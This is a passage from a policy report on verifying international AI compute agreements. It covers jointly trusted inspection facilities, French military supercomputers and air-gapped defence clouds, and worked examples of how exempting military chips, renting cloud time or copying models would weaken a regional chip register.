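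As a simpler precaution, Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a ministry puts its cluster in a separate building, inspectors can visit it without walking past a command centre. Under the EU's energy scheme, by contrast, a ministry's reason for using a separate building would be to avoid reporting.

### A data centre that both sides trust

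Several of the designs would check the work itself in a computing facility that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could share one. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust their results. The inspected side controls the room around them, and can block radio signals, search people as they leave and limit how much information gets out.

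A check of a ministry's training run would then go roughly as follows:

1. The ministry declares the run and keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages.
2. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random.
3. The joint facility repeats those stretches and compares the results with the ministry's copies.
4. It reports only whether they match.

The facility can detect large-scale false reporting by repeating a small random sample of the stretches of computation. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false and the facility recognises every false one it repeats, 60 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The ministry might forge records that pass this test without doing the work, so the facility also needs tests for forgery.

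The checks reveal little information. A thousand results of "match" or "no match" come to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a model with 100 billion internal numbers takes up about 200 gigabytes, so nobody could reconstruct the model from the results. But even a single bit can be useful to a rival if the inspector chooses the question. If the facility also tests what a model can do, for example, a rival could ask whether it recognises a particular submarine from its sound. The ministry would therefore want to approve the questions in advance, but Baker and colleagues note that knowing the questions makes cheating easier.

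The results also have to add up to all the work the chips could have done, like a material balance measured in hours instead of kilograms. For example, a hypothetical military cluster of 2,000 H100s provides 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours if the chips run at half their peak speed.

| | Chip-hours a month |
|---|---|
| Available | 1,440,000 |
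| Confirmed as declared work | 1,368,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 72,000 |

The inspectors have confirmed 95 per cent of the month's hours, and the remainder is far too small for a prohibited run. At that rate, the unaccounted hours reach 576,000 after eight months, which is enough for one. Small unaccounted amounts add up in plutonium accounts in the same way. If the cluster were exempt, a single month would leave enough unexamined hours for two and a half prohibited runs.

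None of this was ready when these designs were published. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list it among the things that still need to be built. Chips with built-in security could provide part of it without a separate facility, by signing a record of the computations they have run. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a limited form of this to test a company's model confidentially. But individual researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of ordinary processors, and a rival government would have more money and time. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

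Some secure chip designs would also stop working if their owner broke the rules. A company might accept this, but an army could hardly depend on chips that a foreign power might switch off in a crisis. For military clusters, chips that report violations are therefore more realistic than chips that prevent them.

### What governments have accepted

Official practice is much more cautious than these designs. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. Governments excluded military AI even though the panel only reviews evidence, the dialogue is only a forum for discussion, and neither carries out inspections.

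In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues treat this as something to build on. However, the agreement concerns how a military system will be used. It has no means of verification, and the two governments could make it without disclosing any of their chips.

### Who should be covered first

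The argument for including military computing depends on the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent any state or company from building an AI that could destroy humanity. If that is the danger, a military programme is as threatening as a commercial one, and secrecy may make it worse because fewer outsiders can notice a mistake. A military exemption would do much less damage to an agreement with the more modest aim of making commercial AI products safer.

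The obvious objection is that no major power would sign. The drafters accept that the United States and China were not worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security. They reply that political will could change once leaders understand the risk. They may be right, but full coverage is then more a plan for a future emergency than a proposal for negotiations now.

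Covering civil chips first is the alternative closest to what governments already do. The IAEA developed its inspectorate and methods by checking peaceful nuclear activities, and a civil chip agreement could train inspectors, test seals and show whether a joint facility can protect secrets. But it would need a rule for chips that switch to military work, such as a duty to report their total number, like the duty that applies to submarine fuel.

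A limit that applies to every user avoids the need to define "military". Under the draft treaty, any user, whether a defence ministry or a bank, may train any number of models below 10²² FLOP. Most specialised military software could probably stay below that level, which appeals to defence ministries but is a drawback for anyone mainly concerned about AI weapons.

The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would be enough to match what takes 10²⁴ today, and inspectors would have to look for clusters 27 times smaller. Their search would then include military sites that were too small to matter when the state signed. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that makes training more efficient, which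 is a far greater demand on armed forces than counting their chips.

Of the three, a common limit with lighter access for sensitive sites is the most coherent, because no class of cluster could legally host a prohibited run. It is also the furthest from what states have accepted. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged approach to it, in which the stages differ in how much states reveal but not in whose clusters count. Early on, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not the models or algorithms. A military cluster could appear in such a report years before foreign inspectors were allowed inside.

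## Military and intelligence clusters in a regional count of AI chips

European governments disclose very different amounts about their military computing. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, has described one of its defence computers in enough detail for an outsider to estimate how many AI chips it has. But when the French armed forces minister announced a classified AI supercomputer in 2024, he declined to give its capacity.

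### Two French supercomputers

The classified machine, Asgard, is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in *Le ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants se dote de la* (2024) that it had ordered the machine from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. Asgard has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance may maintain it. It serves defence companies as well as the armed forces. The OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) dates its launch to early September 2025.

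The ministry's announcement describes Asgard as Europe's largest classified computing capacity dedicated to AI, but does not give its chip count or electrical power. *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (Ruitenberg, 2024) reports that the minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had already refused to discuss capacity that June. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, a trade-press account of the launch, mentions a dense cluster of AI chips but gives no count.

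Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the ministry's AI agency, gave a rough indication of scale in January 2025 when he told members of parliament that retraining a large language model for defence would occupy the whole of the "current" computer (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). It is unclear which computer he meant, because Asgard had not yet arrived. In an interview with the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, he described Asgard as a fairly massive capacity for secret data, which the ministry did not have at the time.

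The CEA's defence computer, EXA1, is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update* (Wiber, 2025) reports that the newer part of EXA1 has 672 nodes built around Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, but does not give the number of chips per node. CALMIP, a computing centre in Toulouse, has Grace Hopper nodes with four chips each. If the CEA's nodes are the same, the newer part of EXA1 holds 2,688 AI chips.

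The machine's speed supports that estimate. Its peak is 180 petaflops, or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which comes to 67 trillion per chip. That matches Nvidia's rating for Grace Hopper in the high-precision arithmetic used for physical simulation.

Such a chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the less precise arithmetic used for AI training. If each achieved 40 per cent of that speed in practice, the 2,688 chips would take about 108 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

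EXA1's older part uses 6 MW and contains ordinary processors, according to CEA's *EXA*. It would therefore not appear in a register of AI chips, and an AI chip count inferred from its electricity use would be far too high.

Asgard might be larger or smaller than EXA1, which the ministry's ranking leaves out because it covers only classified machines dedicated to AI. The CEA has published the hardware of EXA1, which is reserved for defence, but not the work it does. This weakens any general claim that a government cannot reveal how many chips a military computer has.

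### Isolated clouds in Germany, NATO and Britain

Armed forces also buy *air-gapped* clouds, which run a commercial company's software on equipment with no connection to the internet or to the company. In November 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract with NATO's communications agency to supply one for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. It gave the value only as "multi-million" dollars.

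The German armed forces are buying the same product through BWI, their federally owned IT provider. They are due to receive two installations by the end of 2027, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* reports that the equipment will be housed in the armed forces' own data centres. Google Cloud calls the product completely self-contained in a statement in the German parliament's lobby register.

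Public information about British intelligence computing comes from the press. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had championed a contract with Amazon Web Services to host top-secret material. SiliconANGLE's *AWS wins contract to provide cloud storage to UK spy agencies* (2021) relays that MI5 and MI6 would also use the system, as would the Ministry of Defence during joint operations. FedScoop's *AWS inks cloud contract with UK spy agencies* puts the contract's value at up to $1.4 billion over ten years and reports that the data will stay in Britain and that Amazon cannot read it.

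Britain's Ministry of Defence bought an air-gapped Google cloud for £400 million, according to BeBeez's *UK’s Ministry of Defence awards Google Cloud £400m contract* (2025). An EU register would not cover Britain, but a wider European register would need a rule for such systems.

These sums are a poor guide to the number of chips. The whole $1.4 billion would buy about 47,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, but a contract to store and search documents might involve hardly any, since most of the money could go on storage, ordinary servers, software and staff.

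### Three forms of military computing

Some military clusters belong to the state and do only defence work. Others belong to a contractor, or run on its premises, but are isolated from its other customers. Armed forces can also rent commercial capacity on machines that banks and universities also use. The contracts described above are all for isolated systems, although renting shared machines is the normal way to buy cloud computing.

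| Form of computing | Example | Closest Euratom category |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned and dedicated | EXA1 | Plant assigned to defence |
| Contractor-run and isolated | Amazon's cloud for British intelligence | Part of a plant assigned to defence |
| Shared with civil customers | A ministry renting time on a public cloud | Mixed installation |

Article 39 of the Euratom regulation excludes an installation assigned to defence from the account altogether. EXA1 fits that description, but Asgard fits it less well because Lecornu promised computing time to the higher education ministry and other government departments. He said the sharing would follow the CEA's model from the 1960s. Civil researchers could therefore run jobs on a military machine, which makes Asgard resemble a plant that alternates between civil and defence work. A register that exempted the whole machine would also exempt that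 civil work.

Isolated systems run by contractors resemble the part of a plant that France may assign to defence while the rest stays under safeguards. Deutsche Telekom offers isolated Google equipment in the data centres of its subsidiary T-Systems, starting with four racks. If such a system were exempt, the boundary of the exemption would run between racks in a civil building. Four racks would hold 384 AI chips if packed as densely as those in EXA1's newer part, but none if filled with ordinary servers. The German armed forces' cloud is closer to the state-owned form, since a federal company is buying it for military buildings.

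A shared commercial cluster can resemble either kind of mixed installation, depending on whether its customers take turns on the same chips or use different chips at the same time.

The CEA's complex at Bruyères-le-Châtel serves defence and civilian customers on separate machines. One team runs four computing centres there, one each for defence programmes, confidential industrial work, other industrial work and public research. Wiber lists 300 Nvidia A100 AI chips in the industrial centre, which has 23 French companies as partners. An inspector could count these chips without entering the defence centre, just as Euratom can draw the boundary of a balance area inside a larger site.

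Some partners needed to run confidential jobs that the ordinary industrial centre could not accept. The CEA built them a separate cluster with 192 A100s, which has served defence companies since the end of 2022, according to CEA's *Defence computing facilities*. Confidential work could move there without any chip leaving the industrial centre. A register that tracked only transfers of existing chips would have missed the added defence capacity, because the chips were bought for the new cluster.

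### A region with a million chips

To see how much an exemption matters, suppose a region has 1,000,000 identical AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Civil operators hold 950,000, and the other 50,000, or 5 per cent, are in military and intelligence clusters that are exempt from the register.

The region's governments want to know whether anyone could secretly complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold. In practice, chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and each chip would complete

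10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.11 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 32,000 chips, or 3.2 per cent of the region's stock. The 50,000 exempt chips, working together, would finish the run in 58 days and could complete six such runs in a year.

A smaller exemption would not necessarily be safe. If the run lasted a full year instead of 90 days, it would need only about 7,900 chips, or 0.8 per cent of the stock. Even if all 950,000 entries in the civil part of the register were correct, they would not show whether the run took place.

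However, the chips have to work on the same job. If twenty agencies each had an isolated cluster of 2,500 chips, each would need more than three years for the run. The total number of exempt chips therefore sets an upper limit on what the exempt side could do. An inspector would also need the size of the largest cluster, or of any group of clusters with fast enough connections, to know how close the exempt side could come to that limit.

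### One year under three reporting rules

Suppose that over the following year civil operators buy 200,000 chips, scrap 50,000 and hand 15,000 to the defence ministry. Smugglers take another 1,000 out of the region. The ministry also buys 10,000 new chips directly and scraps 5,000 old ones.

| | Civil chips | Exempt chips |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| New deliveries | +200,000 | +10,000 |
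| Scrapped | −50,000 | −5,000 |
| Handed to the ministry | −15,000 | +15,000 |
| Smuggled out | −1,000 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 1,084,000 | 70,000 |

The authority that keeps the register can count civil chips but cannot enter exempt sites. The next table shows what it would learn under three rules. Civil operators report purchases and scrapping under all three.

| | No record of transfers | Recorded transfers | Yearly exempt total |
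|---|---|---|---|
| Civil chips in the books | 1,100,000 | 1,085,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Civil chips found | 1,084,000 | 1,084,000 | 1,084,000 |
| Unexplained shortage | 16,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Information on exempt chips | None | 15,000 arrived from civil operators | 70,000 at the end of the year |

With no record of transfers, the authority would find 16,000 chips missing but could not tell the 15,000 that went to the ministry from the 1,000 that were smuggled. An operator who had sold chips illegally could claim that they went to defence, and the authority would have no way to check. The exemption would then make the civil account unreliable as well as hiding the military one. Under an even weaker rule, operators could delete chips from the register without giving a reason, and the authority would not see that any were missing.

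If operators record each transfer, the 15,000 chips count as an ordinary decrease, and investigators can start looking for the exactly 1,000 that are still unaccounted for. The record also shows that the ministry has acquired a significant number of chips from civil operators, although 15,000 chips would take about 193 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

But the transfer records leave out the 10,000 chips that the ministry bought directly, because those never entered the civil account, like the plutonium from Britain's military reactors at Calder Hall. A ministry that wanted to hide its growth could buy all its new chips directly and have no transfers to report. The authority also would not know how many of the transferred chips still worked, so after several years it could not calculate the ministry's stock by adding up the transfers.

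Reporting the total number of exempt chips each year closes that gap. The authority learns that the exempt stock has grown from 50,000 to 70,000 chips, which raises the stock's capacity from about six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year to almost nine. The IAEA has a similar rule for submarine fuel.

The authority cannot find the smuggled chips from the total alone. An increase of 20,000 on the exempt side could easily account for all 16,000 that disappeared from the civil side, so the authority might stop looking. It also needs to know how many chips the ministry bought and scrapped. The ministry started with 50,000 chips, bought 10,000 and scrapped 5,000, which would leave it with 55,000. It has 70,000, so 15,000 must have come from civil operators, and the other 1,000 missing from the civil side went somewhere else.

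The total must also be broken down by type of chip. Suppose the ministry exchanges 10,000 of its original 50,000 chips for the same number of newer ones that are three times as fast. Its total stays at 50,000, but its chips can now do as much work as 70,000 of the old ones. British plutonium statistics had the same weakness, because a net weight could hide an exchange of reactor-grade for weapon-grade plutonium. The IAEA avoids this problem for uranium by asking for its composition. The equivalent for chips would be a count by model.

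Recorded transfers and a yearly total by chip type would work best together, because each provides a number the other doesn't. Even with both, the authority would not know whether the 70,000 chips were in one cluster or thirty, or whether the ministry had used them to train a model. If the ministry also declared the size of its largest cluster, but not the address, the authority would learn how concentrated the chips were with little further loss of secrecy. To find out how the chips were used, the authority would need the more intrusive methods that researchers have proposed for AI agreements.

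### Renting chips for a few months

A defence ministry may not need exempt chips. The invented training run takes about 69 million chip-hours, while the civil stock at the start of the year provides 8.3 billion a year. The ministry could complete the run by renting less than one per cent of those hours from commercial clouds, without buying or moving any chips.

The authority would not detect this under any of the three rules, because the chips stay in the civil register throughout and their owners do not change. Even if it counted rented chips as exempt while the ministry was using them, a total taken on 31 December would not include a run from March to May.

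When a nuclear plant switches customers, the clean-out between campaigns gives an inspector time to take a physical inventory. A cloud company, by contrast, can reassign a chip within hours by loading different software.

The register would therefore have to count hours as well as chips. Cloud companies already record customers' use for billing, and could report the chip-hours they sell to exempt customers each year without describing the work. For example, a ministry that rented 32,000 chips for 90 days would count as about 7,900 chips used all year. But the count could miss a ministry that rented through an intermediary or from a company outside the region.

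Security rules limit how far armed forces will use this route. Ruitenberg reports that Lecornu called it "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material in a network that was not completely secure. Work on intelligence reports or recordings of submarines is therefore likely to stay on isolated machines. These machines are also easier to count, because someone has to deliver an isolated cloud's racks to a particular building. Renting is more plausible for the early training of a general model on public data, which takes most of the computing and need not involve secrets.

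### Models that cross the boundary

Once a model has been trained on a civil cluster, a ministry can copy it to a military one. The original stays where it was, so nothing is missing on the civil side, as it would be after a shipment of plutonium. The military side gets the result of a long training run without needing the chips that performed it.

France already has an agreement that could lead to such copying. According to Army Recognition, the ministry reached a three-year framework deal in December 2025 with Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models. Rondepierre had told the Assemblée nationale that working with civil AI companies let the ministry use their expertise without turning them into defence contractors. A model that Mistral trained for its business customers could be adapted on Asgard with classified data.

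Adapting a model usually takes much less computing than training it. The newer part of EXA1 has an estimated 2,688 chips. A cluster of that size would need almost three years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP, but could adapt it in about 11 days if adaptation took one per cent as much computing.

A chip count therefore measures how much training the exempt side could do itself, but it is a poor measure of how capable its AI is. Rondepierre argued that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology because anyone can run powerful algorithms on a personal computer without first mastering a complex technology. That is true of finished models. But he said in the same hearing that retraining one large model would take up an entire military computer, so training capacity is still scarce enough to be worth counting.

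Tritium production at Civaux is the closest nuclear parallel, since it does not appear in the uranium account either. But someone has to carry the lithium rods out of the plant, and each rod can go to only one place, whereas a trained model can be copied to any number of military clusters, over a cable or on a storage device.

### Checking the total against sales

In other respects, an account of AI chips would be more reliable than one for plutonium, because chips are separate items. Record-keepers would still have to count the same things, however. The CEA gives 12,960 processors for the older part of EXA1, while Wiber's 6,912 nodes with two processors each make 13,824. The other 864 may have been added later, or may belong to nodes that the lower figure leaves out. Serial numbers would let an inspector identify the processors that appear in only one record.

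The more important advantage is that the suppliers also have records. Armed forces buy most of their AI chips from the same few companies as everybody else. Rondepierre told the French parliament that Nvidia had a near-monopoly and that the ministry had to buy its chips through partners. France and Britain made plutonium in their own reactors, so outsiders had no independent supplier's records to check the official figure against.

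Suppose the invented region starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, sellers' records show 210,000 deliveries, and 55,000 chips are scrapped. The region should then have 1,155,000 chips at the end of the year. The authority finds 1,084,000 civil chips and the ministry declares 70,000, so only the smuggled 1,000 are missing. If the ministry declared 40,000 instead, 31,000 would be missing. The authority would then know that somebody had about as many chips as the training run requires, but not who.

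This check depends on following each sale to the final customer. Nvidia's sales records may list a server manufacturer or distributor rather than the ministry, and second-hand chips can change owners several times. The check would not cover chips that a state made itself for military use. The authority would also need figures for scrapped chips, since a ministry could explain a low total by claiming that it had destroyed chips it was still using. Inspectors could ask to see the destroyed chips, which should be less sensitive than working clusters once the ministry has removed any secret data.

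To get sales records from Nvidia, an American company, a European authority would need its cooperation or a law requiring companies that sell chips in the region to share them. But Nvidia and the US government can probably already estimate how many chips go to European armed forces, so a ministry that refused to give its total to a European authority might be keeping it secret mainly from other European countries.

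Mistakes in a chip account also matter less as time passes. Rondepierre expected the computer the ministry was buying in 2025 to be obsolete within a few years. If the region's stock doubled every two years, 10,000 chips missed in the first count would shrink from one per cent of the total to about 0.03 per cent in ten years, and their owner would probably have scrapped most of them by then. By contrast, plutonium-239, the isotope that matters most for weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so errors in the British records of the 1950s still affect the estimate of what Aldermaston holds.
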